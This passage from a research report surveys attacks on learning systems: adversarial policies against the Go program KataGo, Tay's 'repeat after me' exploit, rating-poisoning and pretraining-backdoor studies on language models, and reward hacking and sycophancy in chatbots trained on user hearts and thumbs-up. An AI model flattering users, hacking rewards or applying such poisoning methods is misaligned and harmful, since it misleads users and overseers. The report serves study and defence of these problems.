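It is hard to say how much the overnight repairs contributed to the win. Libratus led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, or about $9 a hand, and won about $18 a hand after that. The increase fits the players' impression that Libratus was improving, but a rough calculation from the published p-value suggests that luck alone would produce a difference this large about one time in four. The players were also getting tired, and Kim admitted to making big mistakes near the end. Brown and Sandholm's tests against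 Baby Tartanian8 measured the blueprint and the solving during play, but not the self-improver.

### Why its lessons were hard to poison

Once Libratus had chosen a bet size to work on, it calculated a strategy for both sides from the rules of poker, not from how the professionals bet. This protected it from the kind of poisoning that works on spam filters, which learn what spam looks like from spammers' own messages. In their question-and-answer session *Science AMA Series*, Sandholm and Brown (2017) said that the program kept no statistics on its opponents and never looked at their cards, even when they revealed them. A professional who bluffed wildly for a day to mislead it would have taught it nothing about when he bluffed.

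The four players could still have delayed the repair of a more serious gap, without making the existing strategy worse, by using three harmless but unusual bet sizes all day. Libratus would probably have spent the night on those instead. But the players would have needed to know how the program chose its repairs, which Sandholm did not explain until the match was over.

The self-improver normally let the simulated opponent choose between the new bet size and a standard one. A riskier form allowed only the new size, so the calculation assumed that the opponent would use it with his whole mix of strong and weak hands. If a real player used that bet only with strong hands, Libratus might call too often. It therefore used repairs from the riskier form only against an opponent who chose that bet size most of the time.

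### Exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable

Most earlier learning programs for poker tried to find and exploit their opponents' mistakes. A small example shows the drawback.

The pot holds 100 chips and there is one bet left. The opponent has a winning hand half the time and a losing hand half the time, and knows which. He always bets 100 with a winning hand. With a losing hand he can bluff by betting 100, or he can give up the pot. The program has to decide how often to call a bet. The table shows how many chips the program wins per hand on average.

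| The program calls | Opponent always bluffs | Opponent bluffs half the time | Opponent never bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Always | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Calling half the time is the equilibrium strategy. Like tossing a coin in matching pennies, it earns the same whatever the opponent does. A program that always calls wins twice as much against an opponent who always bluffs but nothing against one who never bluffs, so its exploitability is 25. Calling three-quarters of the time halves both the possible gain over equilibrium and the exploitability.

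An opponent can also set a trap. While the program is calling half the time, he loses nothing on average by bluffing, so he can bluff on every hand until the program predicts that he will always bluff and starts calling every bet. Then he stops bluffing and gains 25 chips a hand until the program adjusts. This is manipulation, like the day traders' small purchases in Oslo.

McCracken and Bowling warned in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* that many programs that model their opponents could do arbitrarily badly if the model was wrong. They proposed strategies that limited the possible loss. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm later showed that a program can safely exploit an opponent by risking no more than it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Libratus applied a similar idea within a single hand. If an opponent had lost $372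 through a mistake, Libratus could give back up to $372 while looking for a better strategy.

### Testing each exploit before using it

More recent work suggests that the trade-off can be much better than in the table. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, experimented with Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a compromise strategy achieved 46 per cent of the maximum possible gain and was only 6 per cent as exploitable as the strategy that achieved the full gain.

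Their program assumes an opponent has a weakness only when the statistical evidence is strong, and then builds a strategy to exploit that weakness. Before playing the strategy, the program calculates the most any opponent could expect to win against it, and rejects the strategy if this exceeds a limit set by the user. If an opponent has deliberately created a false pattern, the program may choose a useless strategy, but its expected loss per hand stays within the limit. Another method, which used the same statistics but mixed the equilibrium strategy with a full exploit, exceeded the limit by a factor of nearly 14.

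In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network to recognise weak play from previous hands. In Leduc it won about 1 big blind a hand from a group of weak opponents, against about 0.5 for a similar program without this ability. It also did no worse against equilibrium opponents. That is a weak test of safety, because the program in the table that always calls also does no worse against the opponent who bluffs half the time, and it is the most exploitable of the three. Murgoci and colleagues assumed that weak opponents would not adapt, though they also trained the program against earlier versions of itself.

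### What made the repairs possible

Libratus could calculate its repairs because it had the complete rules of poker and the exact payoff for every outcome. A spam filter has no such rules for calculating whether "meeting" is a sign of good mail. Sandholm and Brown said the main difficulty in applying their methods elsewhere would be turning real situations into models with clearly defined actions and payoffs.

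The approach also relies on the game having two players with opposed interests. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average over many hands if the players take turns in each position. That guarantee disappears with three or more players, though Pluribus, a later program from Carnegie Mellon, still beat professionals at a multiplayer version of the game in 2019.

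Computing power was another limit. Even with about 600 nodes of a supercomputer, Libratus could usually repair only three gaps a night. It also depended on its opponents to find them, so a weakness that none of the four professionals exploited would have stayed in the blueprint.

### How exploitable are poker programs now?

A program can win a match and still be easy to exploit, because its opponents may not have found its worst weakness. A month before the match, *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a test called local best response. The tester has access to the program's strategy and uses the program's bets to calculate how likely it is to hold each possible hand. The tester then chooses the action that would be most profitable if nobody bet again. A perfect opponent would do at least as well, so the tester's winnings are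 a lower limit on the program's exploitability.

The researchers tested several leading programs, including two of the top three from that year's main computer competition. Matches between the top three had been decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand, but the tester won several big blinds per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Grouping similar cards together caused more of the losses than limiting the bet sizes.

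Libratus was not among the programs tested. It avoided grouping cards during actual play, which should have removed a large source of error, but Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability only for smaller games. They also withheld the code because people play this kind of poker for money, so outsiders couldn't run the test.

Researchers still use the same test for full no-limit hold'em. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes a strategy trained for four days on an H200 graphics processor. The tester could only check or call in the first two rounds. After that, it could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet everything. A low score may mean that the strategy is good or that the tester missed its weaknesses.

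Attackers trained against a fixed copy of one particular program can find more weaknesses. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used such attackers on Solly, a program that plays a different bluffing game called Liar's Poker. They won about 1 unit a round against an early version and still won about 0.25 against versions with much more training. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units a round.

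## KataGo, a Go program retrained on attacks that beat it

KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, has to learn its repairs from examples, whereas Libratus calculated them from the rules of poker. Since 2022, researchers have repeatedly trained new opponents to beat KataGo, and its developer, David Wu, has trained it on positions from their attacks.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones don't move, but a player can capture a group of connected enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while it is still on the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

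### Learning from games against itself

KataGo learns by self-play, playing both sides of each game. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to search through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to what the search chose and how the game ended. The feedback is accurate, since the rules settle who won, but KataGo gets it only for positions that come up when it plays itself.

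Programmers measure the amount of search in visits. In each visit, the program follows one line of play to a new position and evaluates it with the network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits a move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that at 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour even on a high-end home computer.

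### An opponent trained on a frozen copy

Wang's team trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The training method was much like KataGo's, except that the adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's would have produced another ordinary Go player. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore submit any position to the network and see the output, but it had no access to the weights.

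The attacking program started from random play and would have lost nearly every game against a full-strength opponent, so the researchers first matched it with early versions of KataGo. They moved on to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough, and later let KataGo search more before each move.

The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. KataGo passed while the adversary still had a few stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and under the scoring rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory containing those stones. The adversary trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect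 the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A new adversary trained against the repaired program learned what the researchers call the cyclic attack. It used this attack to win 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent of 50 games at 10 million. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days (days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor), which was 10 to 14 per cent of KataGo's own training compute, depending on which paper's estimate one uses.

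The same adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the adversary exploits a particular weakness in KataGo and is not a strong player in general.

### The ring that KataGo fails to defend

The position below is invented and much simpler than a real one. KataGo's stones are O, the adversary's are X, and the dots are empty points.

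```
. X X . X X .
X O O O O O X
X O X X X O X
X O X . X O X
X O X X X O X
X O O O O O X
. X X X X X .
```

KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's, and the adversary has almost surrounded the ring from outside. If the adversary moves next, it plays at the gap in the top row and captures all 16 stones of the ring. If KataGo moves next, it can save the ring by playing in the middle and capturing the eight stones inside.

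In a real game, KataGo usually has many chances to capture the inner group and doesn't take them. For most of the game, its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured, when it is too late to save it. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur who took over at the right moment would find the saving move almost every time.

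More search helps only up to a point, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine the moves that would save it.

### Human players copy the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the 2023 paper and a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he then won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, gives a press figure of 14 wins in 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares his strength to an international chess master's, so the attack still takes skill.

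The attack also works on other programs. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. People have done better with the ring, beating both programs as well as FineArt and Sai. A person can adjust to each program's replies, whereas the adversary's search kept predicting the moves KataGo would have made.

Wu wrote in the forum thread that the weakness became known in 2020 or 2021, and that he had found the same misjudgment in Leela Zero and ELF. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited it in play before their work, although many enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

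### Training on positions from the attack

KataGo did not learn from these defeats directly, because the games were not part of its training. In mid-December 2022, Wu changed the training so that 0.08 per cent of self-play games began from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. KataGo played both sides from there and learned from the outcome which side had been winning. The first positions were handwritten, based on the adversary's strategy. Wu later added others that online players had found, and the share of games that began this way grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

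Wu explained in RobertJasiek's thread that KataGo improved gradually, starting with positions shortly before the capture. Later networks could then learn to judge slightly earlier positions, and so on backwards through the game. He expected that an attacker could still win by making the capture inevitable much earlier.

By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even with KataGo limited to 32 visits. But when the researchers resumed the adversary's training against the repaired networks, it learned to win again with a slightly different version of the ring. They and their colleagues repeated this against two later networks. The table shows the newest adversary's win rate each time.

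| KataGo network | Time spent training on attack positions | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at more visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

In February 2024, between the last two tests, Wu added positions from the adversary that had just beaten the December network to KataGo's training data. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. The next adversary, which continued training from the May 2023 one, beat the May 2024 network after only 293 more GPU-days. Its ring was larger and more oblong than the original.

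The May 2023 network had a different design from the later two, and each new adversary built on an earlier one, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that the adversary for the December network, which took 1,098 extra GPU-days, found by chance a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

Training on the attack made KataGo harder to beat. None of the later adversaries matched the original's 97 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute to gain against the May 2023 network than against the network not trained on the attack. The December adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring in every game, which may mean that the retraining had blocked other shapes. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute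 behind much of this work, concludes that the December network is harder to attack but that its defences are still incomplete.

### A gift of two stones

To look for a different kind of attack, the researchers took a very early version of the adversary, which had not yet learned the ring attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting "gift" attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. The adversary used about 6 per cent as much training compute as its victim.

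In this attack, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally capture one in return, but the adversary has arranged the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The superko rule forbids this to prevent endless repetition. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life, which is usually disastrous for KataGo.

The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. Offering the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, and a human could avoid the trap by not offering them.

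The gift attack weakens sooner than the best cyclic attacks as KataGo's visits increase. It was also easy to defend against once Wu knew about it. After he added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the same adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

While training this adversary, the researchers had to correct the feedback they gave it. Games ended after 900 moves, and at first the researchers scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong many games to the limit with long sequences of captures and recaptures, and the researchers worried that it would learn to stall in positions it would eventually lose. They began counting these games as losses, which reduced the share of games that reached the limit from 59 to 22 per cent. Making the penalty larger than the one for the heaviest possible defeat reduced that share to zero.

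### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu trained KataGo on adversarial positions only occasionally and in small amounts. Tseng and colleagues tested whether more intensive training would leave no successful attacks to find. They used a method called iterated adversarial training, starting with the June 2022 network and the original adversary and training each in turn against the other for nine rounds.

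In each round, the researchers first retrained KataGo until its results stopped improving. It played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play normal Go. The researchers then froze the new network and trained the adversary against it.

At 256 visits, each retrained network soon won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. With at least 16 visits, it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. Unlike the spam filter in Dalvi's simulation, KataGo kept its defences against earlier attacks, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But the networks rarely won every game, even though the adversaries were poor players.

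The researchers then tested the final network against adversaries that it had not met in training.

| Adversary | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| New, trained from the very early version | 81% | 4% | – |
| New, trained from the original adversary | 91% | 5% | – |

All three adversaries used rings. The one in the second row left many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could have saved its ring by capturing some of them, but it strengthened a connection within the ring instead and lost the whole group. The adversary in the third row started each game by passing several times.

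So the nine rounds protected KataGo against the two new adversaries when it had enough time to search. But neither result rules out a better attack at high visit counts. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts, so the researchers could not tell whether a stalled adversary had reached its limit. The ninth adversary did well against KataGo at 65,536 visits, although it had never trained against more than 512.

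The repair also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The final network lost 66 per cent of its games against the June 2022 network when each used 4,096 visits. Tseng's team had accepted some loss of strength in exchange for robustness, whereas KataGo's developers want to preserve its strength.

### What attack and defence cost

In this experiment, retraining KataGo took between 8 and 85 GPU-days a round, or 282 in total. Training the adversaries took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days a round, or 5,114 in total, about 18 times as much. A developer who has an example of an attack can therefore fix it with much less compute than the attacker used to find it.

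But the developer also has to find the next attack before someone else does. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days to train, which Tseng's team report as under 5 per cent of the defender's compute. That percentage depends heavily on which compute counts as defence.

| What counts as the cost of defence | GPU-days | Attack's cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
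| Everything, including learning to play Go | 28,296 | 5% |
| The nine retrainings and the eight new adversaries they required | 4,392 | 32% |
| The nine retrainings alone | 282 | 497% |

The first row shows how cheaply somebody can beat a program that was very expensive to build. The second is a better guide to whether hardening a program is worth the money, since KataGo had to learn Go anyway. By that measure, the defender still spent more than the attacker, but only about three times as much. The last row would apply only if other people supplied the attacks for free, as the researchers and online players did for Wu.

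Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient methods of finding attacks, so that a developer could train against many more of them. They also mention programs that keep updating while an adversary is learning to beat them. The adversary would then not have the frozen copy that made these attacks possible, but it might try to influence the updates, as spammers do.

### Does the network's design cause the weakness?

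All the programs known to be vulnerable in 2023 probably used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of the board has to pass through many layers. Wu thought this explained the misjudged rings. Information can travel all the way round a ring and return to where it started, which may be why the network overestimates how safe the stones are.

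Wu had some direct evidence. KataGo's network also predicts which player will own each point at the end of the game, so he could edit a position and watch the prediction change. Wu reports in RobertJasiek's thread that the large errors appeared when he added a connection that closed the ring, but not when a group was surrounded without a closed ring.

To test this explanation, Tseng's team replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from any parts of the board. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as "just shy of superhuman".

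The transformer had the same weakness. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. The cyclic attack can therefore work without a convolutional network. But the transformer had received far less training than KataGo's main networks, and the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

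A network's architecture may still affect how vulnerable it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained one network with only convolutional layers and another that alternated between convolutional and transformer layers. Each network played the original adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The adversary won 70 per cent of its games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's history suggests that such an adversary would win more often.

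### Too narrow an education

Convolutional networks are not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. A program that trains only against copies of itself may not explore unusual positions. It can learn a way of judging groups that works in almost every game but fails on rings, and it doesn't learn to avoid the mistake because no copy has learned to exploit it.

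They also think the networks generalise poorly from one ring to another. The nine adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences are minor to a human, and someone who can beat one version can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo learned to handle each version it trained on but then lost to the next.

The study by Ju and colleagues is some evidence that self-play alone is not to blame. Its networks learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play, yet the convolutional one still lost most of its games from positions with rings. Such rings are presumably rare in strong human play too, so the problem may be too few examples of them in training, whether the games come from self-play or from people.

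Training against a varied population of opponents would be a better test, as would methods designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, such as the one DeepNash used to learn the board game Stratego. If cyclic attacks that take little compute still beat a Go program trained either way, self-play would seem a less likely cause. A conventional self-play program that withstood newly trained adversaries without having trained on rings would also count against the explanation.

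The claim about poor generalisation would be weaker if practice on a limited set of rings protected a network from new ones. The nine-round experiment came close to showing such protection at 4,096 visits, where the two separately trained adversaries won only 4 and 5 per cent of games. But the ninth adversary won 59 per cent with a different ring, so what KataGo had learned did not protect it from all of them. Neither part of the explanation applies much to the gift attack, which depends on a rare effect of the superko rule, not on rings.

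### KataGo's new networks

KataGo has since adopted transformers itself. According to its update log, version 1.17.0, released in July 2026, was the first official version to support them, and the new networks were stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

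There seems to be no published test of these networks against newly trained adversaries. Their ratings don't measure this, because they come from games against other KataGo networks. The June 2022 network was the strongest of its time, yet the original adversary beat it in 97 per cent of games. The earlier transformer's results are also limited evidence, because it was weaker than KataGo's convolutional networks given the same amount of computation and had never trained on positions from the attack.

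## Chatbots that learn from what users say and rate

David Wu chose which attack positions went into KataGo's training. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' reactions has less control, because users decide what to talk about and which replies to praise. Microsoft's Tay is the most famous chatbot to go wrong in public, although it is unclear how much it learned from its users.

### Tay's day on Twitter

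Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked like a teenage girl, on 23 March 2016. Anyone could chat with it on Twitter or the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Tay's website said the chatbot would get "smarter" the more people chatted with it, which would make the experience more personal, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. One of the developers told BuzzFeed that Tay would learn to speak to each person more appropriately (Walker, 2016).

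In less than a day, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. According to CNN (2016), users' main trick was to write "repeat after me", which made Tay tweet whatever came next. Tay signed off shortly after midnight. In a statement to Quartz, quoted in *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

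Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious users. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test and soon had to take it offline again (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*).

### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

A repeat command needs no learning. Tay tweeted the user's text, and doing so did not have to change what it told the next person. In this report's terms, the trick was evasion, because it worked on the system without changing it first. Many accounts nevertheless treat the whole episode as learning. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, for example, describes a bot that used people's responses to refine its model of conversation.

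There is good evidence that many of the chatbot Tay's nastiest tweets were copies of what users had asked it to say. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found this by searching more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets. Switching off the command that let users dictate tweets would have stopped these copies. A list of banned words would have stopped some of them, but Tay apparently had no such list, according to WGBH (2016).

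Tay made other offensive remarks without being asked to. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The Verge took remarks like this as a sign that Tay was learning from some of the abuse. But Microsoft had built Tay from public data and material written by comedians (New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*), and a program that recombines such text could produce that sentence without learning anything on Twitter. Within 15 hours, Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism, so users had not taught it a consistent view.

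flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that users exploited Tay without teaching it anything. That may go too far, since Microsoft did design it to learn and said at the time that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". The way to settle the question would be to show that Tay started using a phrase with strangers after other users had taught it, and had not used it before. Without such evidence, Tay shows that people will attack a public chatbot within hours, but tells us little about whether they can poison one.

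### From a heart to a new chatbot

The companies discussed below train their chatbots on users' reactions in batches. They collect reactions to one version, use them to train the next, and then replace the old one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how this worked at Meta.

Users of the company's chatbot could press on a reply and add a heart, but only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. The researchers collected a million examples, each containing a conversation, the chatbot's reply and a record of whether the user had added a heart. They then trained a separate language model, called a reward model, to predict the chance of a heart, so that it could score replies in place of a person. Next, the chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write replies like the ones that scored best.

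Meta also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, which it had trained on judgments by expert annotators. It weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. The scores below are invented, and adding them up for each reply is a simplification, because Meta used a separate set of prompts for each reward model.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Hearts | Total, hearts at 0 | Total, hearts at 0.1 | Total, hearts at 0.3 |
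|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The flattering reply is less helpful in every column, but it wins once hearts count for enough.

Meta tested the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The two versions trained on hearts received 9.7 and 28 per cent more of them than the version that ignored hearts. Their tone became more positive and bubbly, while their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much training on hearts also produced a chatbot that kept ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often gave hearts at the end of a warm conversation. This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

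Some methods train on ratings directly, without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of replies in which somebody preferred one to the other. For each reply, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. Training then tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(β(r of the preferred reply − r of the rejected reply))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that controls how far the new version may move from the old. At the start both values of r are 0, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 when β is 1. A related method, KTO, works with single replies that users have marked as good or bad. Neither formula takes account of who gave the rating or whether the reply was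 true.

### How honest ratings can mislead

A user can distort the training by praising a false reply, but honest ratings can also distort it if they come from an unrepresentative set of replies. Meta treated every reply without a heart as a negative example. People rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when refusing is right, so the reward model sometimes penalized correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried filtering out this data, but that made little difference. They left it in, along with deliberately misleading examples, and relied on the safety reward model to limit the damage.

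Because hearts were so rare, the researchers raised their share of the training data from 0.1 to 10 per cent. This gave each heart about 100 times its natural weight. At that share, a million training examples include 100,000 hearts, so an attacker who got 1,000 false hearts into the data would supply 1 per cent of them, even if the chatbot sent hundreds of millions of messages.

Users also choose the prompts, and their choices depend partly on earlier replies. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can therefore improve its ratings by leading users to ask for things it already does well. For example, a chatbot that steers people away from tax questions and towards chatting about their pets might get higher ratings without getting better at either.

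### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. No adversary was involved, and OpenAI was trying to please ordinary users.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew there was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

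OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies.

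The same thing happens in the table when the weight on hearts rises. But neither account gives the actual weights or compares the update with a version trained without the new signal, so it isn't clear how much of the problem the thumbs signal caused.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat. The company's safety tests focused on harm caused by malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of real users, who seemed to like it, but it judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings had also helped to train the model, so if people gave a thumbs-up to flattery, that would count as an improvement.

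Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their concern. It released the model because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early trial for users who wanted to give feedback, and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The change to the release rule is probably the most useful, since the testers had already noticed something that the measurements did not show.

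### Two hundred false ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single user could deliberately change what a chatbot tells other users. Their attacker can only write prompts and rate replies. Because he can't write the replies himself, he has to get the model to produce a false statement at least some of the time before he can reward it.

The researchers simulated this user's ratings and mixed them with ordinary ratings from a public dataset. In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples came from the attacker. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download, on this data, and repeated the work with another small model as a check. One of the attacker's aims was to make the model treat an invented animal called a wag as real.

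| What the attacker promoted | Multiple-choice answers before | Multiple-choice answers after | Open-ended answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented animal | 5% | 65% | Back to the original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Back to the original answers |
| Insecure computer code | – | 53% | 60% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a correct statement and a false one. The first two attacks mostly failed on open questions, which are what people usually ask a chatbot. Even 2,000 false ratings out of 5,000 did not make the model repeat the falsehood. In a preliminary test with 5,000 false ratings out of 10,000, the model repeated it in 16 per cent of its answers.

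The result for code is more worrying. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that skip the check that a website is genuine, and it did so in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to overturn what it knows about the world.

They also varied the number of ordinary ratings. With only 100 false ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice test. The ordinary ratings were about other subjects, so they did not train the model to reject the false news. Spam filters have the same weakness with rare words, because few other emails contain them.

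Most of these experiments used KTO. With DPO, the reported effect was 11 per cent on the multiple-choice test and 5 per cent in open-ended answers. This looks much weaker than the effect with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable.

The training in these experiments differed from what companies do. The models had about 7 billion weights, the ratings were simulated, and no other training signal rewarded safe or accurate replies, as some do at Meta and OpenAI. The researchers also tested GPT-5, a much stronger model, but only to check that a user could get it to produce the false statements, and they didn't train it on the ratings. They note that commercial chatbots may have safeguards the researchers could not test. The study therefore shows that ratings can change more than a model's tone, but not that one person could change ChatGPT.

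### Why 250 documents are not 250 ratings

A better-known experiment seems to suggest that being larger does little to protect a chatbot. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In their main experiment, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

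The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models more text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text.

Hillel and colleagues cite this result, and also found in their own experiment that the number of false examples mattered more than their share. But 250 false ratings would not necessarily have the same effect as the 250 documents. Whoever writes a document controls every word of it, and these documents averaged about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone rating a reply only judges whether the model's text is good. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that such feedback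 affects a model less directly and less predictably than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of training.

The backdoor phrase was also so rare that the model learned nothing else about it from ordinary text. If an attacker praises false answers to a common question, honest users will also be rating answers to that question, and their ratings can counter the attacker's. Fewer honest users will rate answers about a made-up animal or an obscure company, so an attack on those topics is more like one that uses documents.

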